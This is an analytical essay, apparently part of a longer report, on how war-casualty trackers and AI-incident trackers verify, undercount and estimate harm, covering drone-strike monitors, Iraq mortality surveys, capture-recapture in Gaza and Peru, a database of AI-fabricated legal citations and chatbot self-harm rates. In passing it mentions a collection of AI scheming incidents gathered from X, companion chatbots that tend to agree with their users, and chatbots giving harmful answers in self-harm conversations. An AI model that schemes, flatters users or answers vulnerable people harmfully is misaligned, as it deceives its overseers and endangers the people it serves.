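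The officials often can't have known much about the dead. Fifteen of the articles mentioned that nobody had identified them. In one of these, an official counted fifteen dead "militants" and said their bodies were unidentifiable. American rules from 2008 allowed drone operators to fire at unidentified armed men of military age who were linked to suspicious activity, as The Intercept (2014) pointed out when it criticized outlets that kept calling unidentified victims militants. Officials also got basic facts wrong. After a strike in Datta Khel in March 2011, Pakistani security officials described the target as a house full of Taliban fighters. Convincing evidence later showed that the missiles had hit tribal elders meeting at an open-air bus depot.

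A rule that counts outlets will mistake repetition for corroboration whenever access is poor. Counting original sources fixes this. Columbia Law School did so in its recount of the 2011 strikes, treating any number of anonymous officials as a single source. By that standard, the militant count for 16 of New America's 27 strikes had only one source and would have failed a two-source test.

Bergen and Rowland of New America dismissed the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate of 3 to 24 civilian deaths in 2012 because it drew partly on a Pakistani outlet they considered unreliable and on the claims of a Taliban commander. The Bureau answered that the outlet had to be Dawn, The Nation or The News, all of which New America used regularly. The commander's claim, which appeared in a Reuters story, concerned two civilians in one strike. So New America was rejecting reports of civilian deaths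 from the same outlets it trusted on militants.

A better defence is that every available source was biased. The Taliban had good reasons to exaggerate civilian deaths, as the Stanford and NYU researchers accepted. If officials hide roughly the same share of civilian deaths every year, a count based on their statements will be too low but will still show the trend. That is a big assumption here, because between 2004 and 2007 the Pakistani government was passing off American strikes as its own operations, car bombs or accidental explosions. Unlike calling dead civilians militants, this removed whole strikes from the record.

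Timing was a further weakness. Chris Woods, then at the Bureau, complained in Global Issues' *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* (2012) that New America relied on a few reports from immediately after each strike, though crucial facts could take months to emerge. He cited an Associated Press investigation, based on interviews with 80 witnesses, that found new evidence of civilian deaths in 20 percent of its sample. A strict tracker can deal with this by reopening old records, but it has to do so consistently. New America did not add 69 children killed in a single 2006 strike to its data until August 2012, although Pakistani newspapers had published their names and ages within weeks of the strike.

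### How the UN verifies a death

UN human rights offices look for different kinds of source, so they are less likely to treat several reports of one person's claim as confirmation. In Afghanistan, the UN mission required at least three independent types of source for each incident of civilian harm, such as a victim, a doctor and a local official. In Ukraine, UN monitors interview survivors, relatives and witnesses, visit the site if they can, and compare the accounts with medical records, official documents, photographs and video. They count a death when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened as described. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires, but the monitors apply it to each death, and they keep a case that falls short open until more evidence arrives.

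The UN human rights office verified about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, up from about 2,100 in 2024. That brought its total since the full-scale invasion of February 2022 to about 15,000. Because the office used the same standard for verifying deaths in both years, the rise is fairly good evidence that the war became deadlier for civilians, at least in the places the monitors can reach.

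The total is a much weaker guide to how many civilians have died. The office warns that the real figures are probably considerably higher, because information from some places with the heaviest fighting arrives late or not at all, and it has no free access to territory under Russian occupation. By mid-June 2022 it had verified 1,348 civilian deaths in the besieged city of Mariupol. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights commissioner, said the actual toll there was likely to be thousands higher. Verification therefore misses the most deaths where the violence is worst, and any difference between the verified figures for Mariupol and Kyiv would partly reflect differences in access.

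### A database of fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, runs an unusually narrow AI tracker that lists only court decisions about material that generative AI invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

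Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court or tribunal "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material and the decision discusses the use of AI more than in passing. An accusation by the other side is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a "judgment call on my part".

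Charlotin can mostly wait for a judge to examine a filing before he records it, and a sceptical reader can usually look up the decision. That is a very good position for an AI tracker. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, has to word its entries around allegations that may never be settled. An American federal appeals court has cited Charlotin's figures, as the legal data company Vaquill noted.

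The database had 206 cases in July 2025, when MPR News (2025) reported on it, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives figures of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

The decline is probably real, but the latest quarters are incomplete. Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases in the version of 10 October, and the database grew by 150 in the next six weeks or so. It had only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. The third-quarter figure may therefore rise further.

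The rule also leaves out a good deal:

- Fake citations that no judge noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before anyone ruled on them.
- Fake citations that a court noticed but did not connect to AI. National Magazine, which covers the Canadian legal profession, reported 138 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases between January 2024 and April 2026. The courts found or presumed AI use in 102 of them. Most of the other 36 would presumably fail Charlotin's test.
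- Bad legal work that contains no invention. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, includes arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's mistakes. If better models make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, the count will fall faster than the harm.

Coverage depends on access to court records as well, and about two thirds of the October entries were American.

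Other trackers of the same problem use different criteria. The barrister Matthew Lee counts both suspected and confirmed cases in the UK, and had reached 100 when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. It found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a victim statement that would make the judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The appeal judges condemned a police officer preparing evidence in this way, but their complaint was not about invented law, so the case might well fall outside Charlotin's database.

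### How readers mistake a minimum for a total

A verified count is usually first reported with the words "at least" or "confirmed", but headlines can easily drop them. Dropping them does the most damage when the count is zero, because "no confirmed civilian deaths" sounds almost the same as "no civilian deaths". Bergen and Rowland's CNN article shows how different the two can be. According to Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, New America's data for 2012 supported only the claim that anonymous officials, quoted in a particular set of articles, had reported no civilian deaths. Reputable outlets had suggested possible civilian casualties in six of the 27 strikes. For one, on 24 May, The News and Britain's Channel 4 quoted a local witness who described the deaths of worshippers at a mosque.

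Strict checking can make this mistake more likely. Readers can see from a range of 3 to 24 deaths that the evidence is poor, but a single verified number looks like the answer. A tougher test usually produces a lower total, and readers can't tell from the number how much lower, yet they reasonably assume that the organisation with the toughest test has the most accurate total.

Even Charlotin, who built the database, can find its total hard to interpret. In July 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had listed. By November 2026, when the database had eleven times as many entries, he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, since courts handle an enormous number of filings. But the database can't show whether he is, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain errors that no judge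 caught.

Readers can also read too much into a strict count. Vaquill imagines a law firm's managing partner who mistakes the 2,184 entries of October 2026 for 2,184 sanctions against lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

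## The case for estimating what reports miss

Statisticians who study war deaths think that every list, like Charlotin's, leaves out an unknown number of cases, whether its criteria for inclusion are loose or strict. A list of reported events is not a random sample, because reporters, relatives, officials and editors decided what went into it, often for reasons that had little to do with how many people died.

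The trend can mislead too, if the share of deaths reported changes. Suppose 1,000 people die violently in one year and newspapers report half of them. The next year 8,000 die, but most reporters have fled and the papers report only 5 percent. The recorded count falls from 500 to 400 even though far more people died. Something like this happened in Guatemala between 1960 and 1990. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that Guatemalan newspapers reported more than half of political killings in quiet years and under 5 percent in the most violent ones.

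### Two surveys and a count in Iraq

A mortality survey uses a random sample of households instead of relying on the deaths the press selects. Interviewers ask each household who has died since a given date, and researchers apply the death rate to the whole population. In a war, interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring homes, because travelling to thousands of scattered addresses would be slow and dangerous. Neighbours often suffer from the same bombing, so an estimate from 40 homes on one street is less precise than one from 40 homes spread across a province.

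Burnham and colleagues, a team from Johns Hopkins University and Al Mustansiriya University in Baghdad, published their survey of deaths in Iraq in The Lancet. Iraqi doctors visited 50 clusters of 40 households between May and July 2006 and asked about every death since January 2002. The team used data from 47 of the clusters. Households reported 629 deaths, of which 547 occurred after the invasion, and 300 of those were violent. The 12,801 people in the sample represented about 26 million, so each violent death in it added roughly 2,000 to the national estimate.

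*Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of a larger survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization ran in 2006 and 2007. The households' answers gave a rate of 0.80 violent deaths per 1,000 people per year after the invasion, and the researchers raised this rate twice. Interviewers had skipped 115 dangerous clusters, mostly in Anbar and Baghdad, so the researchers used Iraq Body Count's data to estimate how much deadlier those places were. This raised the rate to 1.09. They then assumed that households had left out 35 percent of violent deaths, which raised it to about 1.67 (1.09 divided by 0.65).

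The table compares both surveys with Iraq Body Count (IBC) for March 2003 to June 2006.

| | Lancet survey | Iraq Family Health Survey | Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Household interviews | Household interviews | Mainly press reports, plus morgue, hospital and official records |
| Sample | 1,849 households in 47 clusters | 9,345 households in 971 clusters | None; every death that passes its test |
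| Whose deaths | Civilians and fighters | Civilians and fighters | Civilians |
| Violent deaths | 601,027 | 151,000 | 47,668 |
| 95 percent range | 426,369 to 793,663 | 104,000 to 223,000 | None |

IBC's figure has since grown by about 10 percent as late evidence came in. Its monthly totals, printed in *The importance of documenting the casualties of armed conflict* (Ward and Hamourtziadou, 2024), now add up to 52,228 for the same months. The increase is useful but far too small to explain the gap with either survey.

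### Documented, violent and excess deaths

The three sources measure different things, and people often ignored this in the public argument. A documented death is one that a tracker can support with a source. An estimate of violent deaths includes those that nobody documented, and in Iraq it also included fighters. Burnham and colleagues didn't ask whether the dead had been fighters, because families would probably have hidden it and the question could have put the interviewers in danger.

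Excess deaths are all deaths above the number that would have occurred without the war, including deaths from disease, bad water or a lack of hospital care. Burnham and colleagues found 5.5 deaths per 1,000 people per year before the invasion and 13.3 after it. Multiplying the difference of 7.8 per 1,000 by 26.1 million people and 3.3 years gives about 670,000 deaths, close to the 654,965 that their statistical model produced. Their companion report, *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq*, estimates that about 53,000 of the excess deaths were non-violent.

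An estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the pre-war death rate. The columnist Fred Kaplan argued in Slate that the United Nations put that rate at 10 per 1,000, which would cut the excess from 7.8 to 3.3. Burnham and his co-author Les Roberts replied that 5.5 was normal for a young population, since Jordan's rate was 4.2 and Iran's 5.3. They added that if households had forgotten pre-war deaths, they had probably forgotten later ones too, which would make the survey's post-invasion rate too low.

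Later surveys found even lower pre-war rates. Alkhuzai and colleagues reported 3.19 for southern and central Iraq. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, reported 3.7 for males and 2.1 for females. The UN's figure may have been much too high, or people may forget old deaths faster than recent ones. Probably both are partly true. If people do forget this way, a survey will overstate the increase in the death rate.

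The estimate of 601,027 violent deaths is mostly unaffected by this problem, because only two of the 82 pre-invasion deaths that households reported were violent. Its accuracy depends on whether the interviewers reached a representative set of homes and recorded what they heard.

### The dispute over the Lancet survey

Interviewers were supposed to pick a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a starting house, and continue next door until they had 40 households. Critics said this method introduced "main street bias". Car bombs and attacks on patrols happen mostly on busy roads, so people who live near those roads may be more likely to die.

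In Slate, Burnham and Roberts answered that every block had an equal chance of selection, that a cluster usually spanned two or three blocks, and that most victims probably died away from home. Kaplan countered that many Iraqis had no job and little petrol, and avoided the other sect's neighbourhoods, so they may well have died close to home. The claim of equal chances is hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which could never start on a street that crossed no main street, but the size of the bias is unknown.

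Three members of IBC instead asked what else would have to be true if the survey's estimate were right. In *Reality checks*, Dardagan, Sloboda and Dougherty (2006) concluded that about 1,000 Iraqis a day would have died violently in the first half of 2006, and public sources would have reported fewer than a tenth of those deaths. Some 800,000 people would have suffered serious injuries in two years, and under a tenth of them would have received any hospital treatment. Families would also have received half a million death certificates that officials never recorded issuing, because households in the survey had produced a certificate for 92 percent of the deaths for which interviewers requested one.

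Burnham and Roberts could point to real failures in official records. In July 2006 the health ministry reported no violent deaths in Anbar, one of the most violent provinces. This is a good reason not to trust the ministry's totals, but it doesn't explain where the wounded went.

The surveys also disagree about the trend. Alkhuzai and colleagues converted all three sources into violent deaths per day.

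| Period | Lancet survey | Iraq Family Health Survey | Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 to April 2004 | 231 | 128 | 43 |
| May 2004 to May 2005 | 491 | 115 | 32 |
| June 2005 to June 2006 | 925 | 126 | 55 |

If the Lancet survey was right, the share of violent deaths that IBC counted fell from 19 percent to 6 percent as the war got worse, much as press coverage did in Guatemala. But for the Lancet survey to be right, the Iraq Family Health Survey would have had to miss 87 percent of violent deaths in the last period, which Alkhuzai and colleagues considered highly improbable. IBC's trend looks doubtful even when compared with their survey. Between the second and third periods, IBC's count rose by 72 percent, while the survey's estimate rose by 10 percent. Some of that difference may come from sampling error, and some from a shift from killing fighters to killing civilians.

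Burnham made the dispute harder to settle. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asked him for the questionnaire, the instructions for choosing streets, and the number of clusters that interviewers had moved for safety. According to AAPOR (2009), he replied that the Lancet paper described the methods and that the team had released the data, and he refused to provide anything more. AAPOR found that he had violated its disclosure rules.

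Johns Hopkins separately barred Burnham from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by the study's results, as Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009) reported. According to the correction in The Lancet, which ZNetwork (2009) reprinted, many survey forms contained names, although the team had promised participants not to collect them. Neither finding shows that the estimate was wrong, but readers need the instructions that Burnham withheld to judge how much main street bias matters.

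Spagat also found that one cluster listed 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the survey's coverage period had ended. These 24 deaths account for about 50,000 deaths in the national estimate.

The Iraq Family Health Survey also has weaknesses. Its two upward adjustments roughly double the estimate. The first assumes that the unvisited clusters in Baghdad were four times as deadly as the visited ones. This adjustment relies on IBC's data, which partly explains why the survey agrees with IBC about where people died. Spagat considers the argument for the second adjustment weak. The systematic review *Iraq War mortality estimates* adds that the published paper doesn't indicate whether interviewers requested death certificates, and that some households may have been unwilling to disclose a cause of death.

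Hagopian and colleagues, who included Burnham, tried again in 2011 with a better design. They drew 100 areas at random from population data and picked the starting rooftop in each from satellite images, which removed the main street problem. They estimated about 405,000 excess deaths from 2003 to 2011, or 461,000 after adding deaths in households that had left the country. It is very hard to accept both this estimate and the earlier survey's, which was 655,000 in less than half the time.

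In a 2024 reappraisal, Spagat rejects the Lancet survey, its smaller predecessor from 2004, and an opinion poll that implied more than a million deaths. The better surveys give fairly similar results, and IBC's count falls in the middle of their range once he adds fighters. Spagat isn't neutral, since he helped develop the main street criticism in 2006, but the comparison doesn't depend on that criticism.

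Spagat's result is the strongest objection to the statisticians' case. A small group of volunteers reading the news came closer to the true death toll than a survey in a leading medical journal. But nobody could have known this from IBC's list alone. In 2006 the list was compatible with 100,000 violent deaths or 600,000, and it took several more surveys to show which figure was nearer. The comparison also covers a war that the world's press followed closely, so it is weak evidence about lists on subjects that get less attention.

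### Estimating from the overlap between lists

Where a survey is impossible, researchers can sometimes estimate the missing deaths from the lists. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one list has the names of 60 dead and another has 50, and 30 people are on both. The second list includes 30 of the 60 people on the first, or half. If it also includes half of all the dead, and it has 50 names, there are 100 dead. The estimate is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of people on both: 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together have 80 different people, so an estimated 20 are missing from both.

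The estimate is reliable only if four assumptions hold. Both lists must cover the same population, with the same dates and definitions. Researchers must match people correctly. Being on one list must not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. And no group of victims should be much harder for the compilers of both lists to find. The table keeps the lists at 60 and 50 names and changes only the overlap.

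| Names on both lists | Estimate | What could produce this overlap when 100 people died |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | The lists are independent |
| 40 | 75 | Both compilers read the same newspapers |
| 25 | 120 | Researchers miss five matches because of different spellings |
| 20 | 150 | Each list serves a different community |

Shared sources bias the estimate downwards. In the second row, the lists name 70 people between them, and the formula gives an estimate of five missing when the real number is 30. A press-based tracker can therefore look nearly complete when it is compared with another press-based tracker that has the same gaps.

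A third list lets researchers test whether two of the lists overlap more than chance would predict, and correct for any excess. They still can't observe the people who are on no list, so they have to assume that the same pattern holds for those people too.

In January 2025 Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues published a capture-recapture estimate of deaths from injuries in Gaza in The Lancet. They matched hospital records, an online form on which relatives reported deaths to the health ministry, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95 percent range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, so by this estimate it had missed about 41 percent. Relatives may have been less likely to fill in the form if a hospital had already recorded the death. That would reduce the overlap between the hospital records and the form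 and raise an estimate based on only those two lists, which is one reason to use three lists.

A household survey later provided an independent check on the capture-recapture estimate. Michael Spagat, the Norwegian statistician Jon Pedersen, the Palestinian pollster Khalil Shikaki and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households around the new year of 2025. They estimated about 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800, and about 8,500 excess deaths from other causes. The ministry's count had risen by about 8,000 between the end dates of the two studies. If it was still missing 41 percent of violent deaths, the capture-recapture estimate would have reached roughly 78,000 by January, well inside the survey's range. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is much better evidence than either estimate alone. However, interviewers couldn't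 enter some of the worst-hit areas and had to rely on people displaced from them.

Deaths are harder to estimate when the lists of victims overlap little, as happened in Peru. In 2003 its truth commission estimated that 69,280 people had died or disappeared in the conflict of 1980 to 2000, although the available lists identified fewer than 25,000. It attributed 46 percent of the deaths to Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, and 30 percent to the state. But human rights organisations had recorded few of Shining Path's victims, so the commission had few records to match against its own list of them. Its statisticians therefore estimated the Shining Path figure indirectly, by subtraction.

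In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon directly estimated the deaths caused by the Shining Path. He put total deaths at about 48,000 and concluded that the state had killed the most people. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the original estimate, replied that Rendon's modelling choices made his figures too low. They and a colleague used additional lists to estimate a new total of about 58,000. All three totals are roughly double the number of identified victims or more, so it seems safe to conclude that most deaths went unrecorded. Who killed more people was a highly contentious political question in Peru, and the answer depended on the part of the data where the lists overlapped least.

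### Why AI databases can't yet support such an estimate

Applying capture-recapture to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM) would probably underestimate the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the two rely on substantially the same news sources, which would make their overlap too large and the estimate too low, as in the example of the shared newspapers.

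Matching is also a problem because AIM splits some incidents and the AIID sometimes groups related events under one title. Researchers would have to rebuild both databases around a common unit, such as one harmed person, before they could count matches.

Even then, there would be very few cases to match. For the self-harm conversations of 2025, the AIID has only six individual cases and AIM has three. If all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, the formula would give a total of six. If two were, it would give nine, and if one was, 18, so a single disputed match could double the estimate. With no shared cases, the formula would give no estimate.

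The biggest obstacle is that incidents in private conversations may never become public. Capture-recapture can estimate how many newsworthy cases both databases missed, but the overlap between them can't account for cases that never become public. Adding a list from social media, like the collection of scheming incidents from X, could instead lead to an overestimate, because the list would share almost no cases with the databases, making the estimate enormous and unstable.

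A better start would be a narrow and serious harm, such as deaths that followed chatbot conversations. Researchers could match individual people across lists from coroners, courts and the press, but coroners would first have to record chatbot use routinely.

### Separating harm from exposure

A count of AI incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating rates instead. Their framework estimates harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur) separately and compares how fast each has changed between two periods. A constant bias, such as a newspaper always missing half the cases, then cancels out.

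The analyst begins with a question in a fixed form: how many *risk events* occur per *timeframe* among a given *subject* with a given *opportunity* for harm? In the self-harm case, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a harmful answer, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period with the best evidence available:

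- Tier 1: read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
- Tier 2: combine partial sources and proxies. Incident databases provide a minimum for harm.
- Tier 3: ask experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4: abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Finally, the two trends place the question in one of four trajectories.

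| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable".

No complete source exists for the self-harm case, so Mengesha and colleagues worked at Tier 2. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18 percent were American, and ChatGPT received about 75 percent of visits to the main chatbots, which implies roughly 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States. The same method gives 243 million for December 2025. Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent to the number of users gives about 50,000 relevant conversations in a week at the start of 2024. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests of successive models, which gave about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent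 in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with harmful answers (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.57 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level (1.7 divided by 3; the paper inverts the fraction). Because exposure rose while this rate fell, the trajectory counts as "mitigating". That label is a little too comforting, since by the same estimate there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. People planning crisis services need the total number of harmful conversations, even though the rate is more useful for judging the safeguards.

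### What the self-harm estimate rests on

The assumption that ChatGPT's figures hold for every chatbot became more important over the two years, as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 percent to around 60 percent. It is least convincing for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The calculation also applies a rate that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both full years, and assumes that user numbers changed steadily between known figures.

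Some of these assumptions barely affect the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so the user numbers and the 0.15 percent almost entirely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The improvement from 60 to 33 percent comes from OpenAI's test results and the dates it changed models.

Applying those results to other companies probably overstates the improvement, but there might still be one after correcting for this. Suppose ChatGPT hosted 65 percent of the relevant conversations in 2025, and all other chatbots stayed at 60 percent bad answers. The overall share of bad answers would still fall, to about 43 percent. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's tests may overstate the progress in real conversations. The tests used only difficult cases, and models can behave worse as a real conversation gets longer. If the rate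 of bad answers in ordinary use barely changed, there would be no evidence left for "mitigating."

Mengesha and colleagues use simulation to express their uncertainty. They assume, with 95 percent confidence, that each harm estimate is within a factor of two of the true value and each exposure estimate is within a factor of 1.5. The resulting weights are 58.6 percent for "mitigating", 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating".

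The 58.6 percent figure includes a penalty for disagreement among the simulated outcomes about the direction of the trend, so it is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these inputs, about 82 percent of the outcomes are "mitigating" and 14 percent "escalating". The method keeps only the difference, about 69 percent, divides it between the two trajectories in proportion, and calls the rest "unclassifiable". This caution seems sensible because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although one was calculated from the other, so it cannot represent the main risk, a shared error in OpenAI's tests.

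Insurers want similar ratios because premiums depend on expected losses per customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots an index of AI incidents against an index of usage, but warns that frontier AI changes too fast for actuarial models built on past losses. The self-harm estimate has the same problem. Most of its 2025 conversations took place before OpenAI's October update, and a rate averaged over the year describes neither the old AI models nor the new ones.

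The framework gives a firmer answer for self-driving cars. Reported crashes involving injury or property damage in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They put 91 percent of the weight on "mitigating". They could not reach a classification for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors or deepfake investment scams. The main difference is that a federal regulator has required companies to report these kinds of self-driving car crashes since 2021.

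## The case for making governments and companies disclose

Data on self-driving crashes are good because companies have to disclose them. Human rights lawyers have wanted the same requirement for governments that carry out air strikes. A government that fires a missile knows when and where, and usually has video of the target, so it doesn't have to piece the strike together from newspaper stories.

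*Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah, 2012), a report from the Human Rights Clinic at Columbia Law School, calls outside estimates of drone deaths "an inadequate and dangerous substitute" for official ones. Grut and Shah had recounted the deaths from a year of strikes in Pakistan. They thought the trackers could fix some of their mistakes, but even a perfect tracker would depend on reporters who couldn't reach the scene. They also worried about how people used the totals. Trackers add up news reports, journalists quote the sum, and after enough repetition readers take it for a body count. People who think they already know how many people the strikes killed have less reason to ask the government.

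They asked the United States to publish, as far as practicable:

- how many people its drone strikes had killed or injured outside Afghanistan;
- how many of the dead it regarded as lawful targets;
- how many it did not, with separate figures for people who died near a target and people it had mistaken for one;
- the number of strikes, with the date and place of each;
- the legal standards and definitions behind these categories.

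Officials objected on national security grounds. In court, the government would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had any records on drone strikes. Grut and Shah replied that American officials already released some of this information for Afghanistan without compromising security. Militants would also learn very little from a date and a place, since they knew where the missiles had landed.

### The official figures of July 2016

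Four years later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published part of what Columbia had asked for. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers the period from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015 and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reports that 473 strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

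Three monitors had figures for the same years. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) contains the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures, Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) contains New America's, and Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) contains the third set.

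| Source | Countries | Civilian deaths, 2009–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Not specified | 64–116 |
| Long War Journal | Pakistan, Yemen | 207 |
| New America | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia | 216–254 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia | 380–801 |

The monitors' counts of strikes were close to the government's. The Long War Journal counted about 470 in the two countries it covered. New America counted 484 in three countries, excluding two strikes from the last weeks of George W. Bush's presidency. This is some evidence that outsiders missed few strikes, although two lists can have similar totals without containing the same events.

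The Bureau's minimum count of civilian deaths was six times the government's. The Bureau also pointed out that the minimum totals for everyone killed were close, at 2,436 for the government and 2,753 for itself. These totals alone can't show whether the two sides counted the same deaths and disagreed only about who was a civilian, or whether the government missed about 316 dead civilians altogether. The Bureau's minimum is higher by 317 for all deaths and by 316 for civilian deaths, which fits the second explanation just as well as the first. The near-match between those two differences is probably a coincidence.

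ODNI offered three possible reasons for the gap: the government had intelligence that might show that a supposed civilian belonged to an armed group, its analysts had video from before, during and after a strike, and militants planted false stories in the local press that monitors relied on. All three are plausible, but ODNI declined to discuss specific incidents, so outsiders could not check whether they explained any of the disputed deaths.

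Three well-documented strikes make the official minimum hard to believe. The 2009 attack on al-Majala in Yemen killed 41 civilians, by the lower of the published counts. The 2015 strike on Shawal killed the two hostages whose deaths Obama had acknowledged. Grut and Shah considered 24 civilians from the 2011 strike on an elders' meeting at Datta Khel particularly well identified. These three strikes account for 67 civilian deaths, more than the official minimum of 64 for all 473 strikes. Even the official maximum would leave only 49 for the other 470. Officials may have classed some of the elders as combatants, or they may not have known who was there. After al-Majala, a leaked record of General David Petraeus's meeting with Yemen's president suggested that the Americans didn't know how many civilians they had killed.

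The Long War Journal thought the official range might be right, but it also said it couldn't close the gap without data on each strike. Of the items on Columbia's list, the government had published totals, the number of strikes and a definition. It had left out the dates and places, which anyone would need to compare its records with someone else's. Article 36, a British campaign group, cited Faisal bin Ali Jaber, whose brother-in-law, a cleric who preached against extremism, died in a strike in Yemen. Jaber pointed out that relatives couldn't tell whether the official total included the people they had lost.

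The figures for 2016 were closer. Purkiss (2017) reported that officials acknowledged 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, while the Bureau counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths. But a published figure may not be the best one the government has. After an American raid in Yemen in January 2017, General Joseph Votel apologised for killing between four and 12 civilians. NBC News later found internal American estimates of at least 16, and researchers who visited the scene for the Bureau counted 25, according to an article in the archive kept by Airwars.

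### What the coalition did with Airwars' evidence

The war against Islamic State (ISIS) is a fuller test, because the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria published far more. For 52 months it released the date, target and nearest large town for most of its strikes. It also assessed allegations from outsiders and published the results each month.

Airwars' *US Military assessments of civilian harm* describes how Airwars and the coalition worked together. Airwars passed on claims of civilian harm, and the coalition sent back more than 100 formal requests for details. From 2016 the military also gave Airwars the map coordinates of 917 events it had assessed, including events it had rejected. The coordinates helped Airwars match each claim to a strike when several strikes had hit the same area on the same day. Both sides found errors in their own records this way.

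A Pentagon review found that outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian deaths and injuries that the coalition acknowledged causing. But the coalition accepted very few claims. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said the coalition finished assessing 218 reports in December 2017 and judged six to be credible, 207 non-credible and five duplicates.

The published reasons for these rejections were usually a sentence long. In late 2021, after a lawsuit, The New York Times published more than 1,300 of the underlying assessments, and Airwars could finally find out what had happened to its evidence. It took 91 incidents from December 2016 to October 2017 for which the coalition had asked it for help, and matched 70 of them to the released files. In Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022), Airwars reported the results:

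- The coalition accepted responsibility in three of the 70 cases and rejected 67.
- It had already rejected at least 18 of them before Airwars replied, and there was no sign that it reopened any.
- It closed 15 because Airwars couldn't say exactly which victims had died in which place, instead of searching several areas.
- Only seven went beyond an initial checklist on which a single "no" ended the assessment.

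One of the rejected cases concerned strikes in eastern Mosul on 3 January 2017 that reportedly killed up to 22 civilians. The coalition asked which victims had died in which of three neighbourhoods. Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The coalition then closed the case, saying it had carried out no strikes in another of the three, Mushayrifa.

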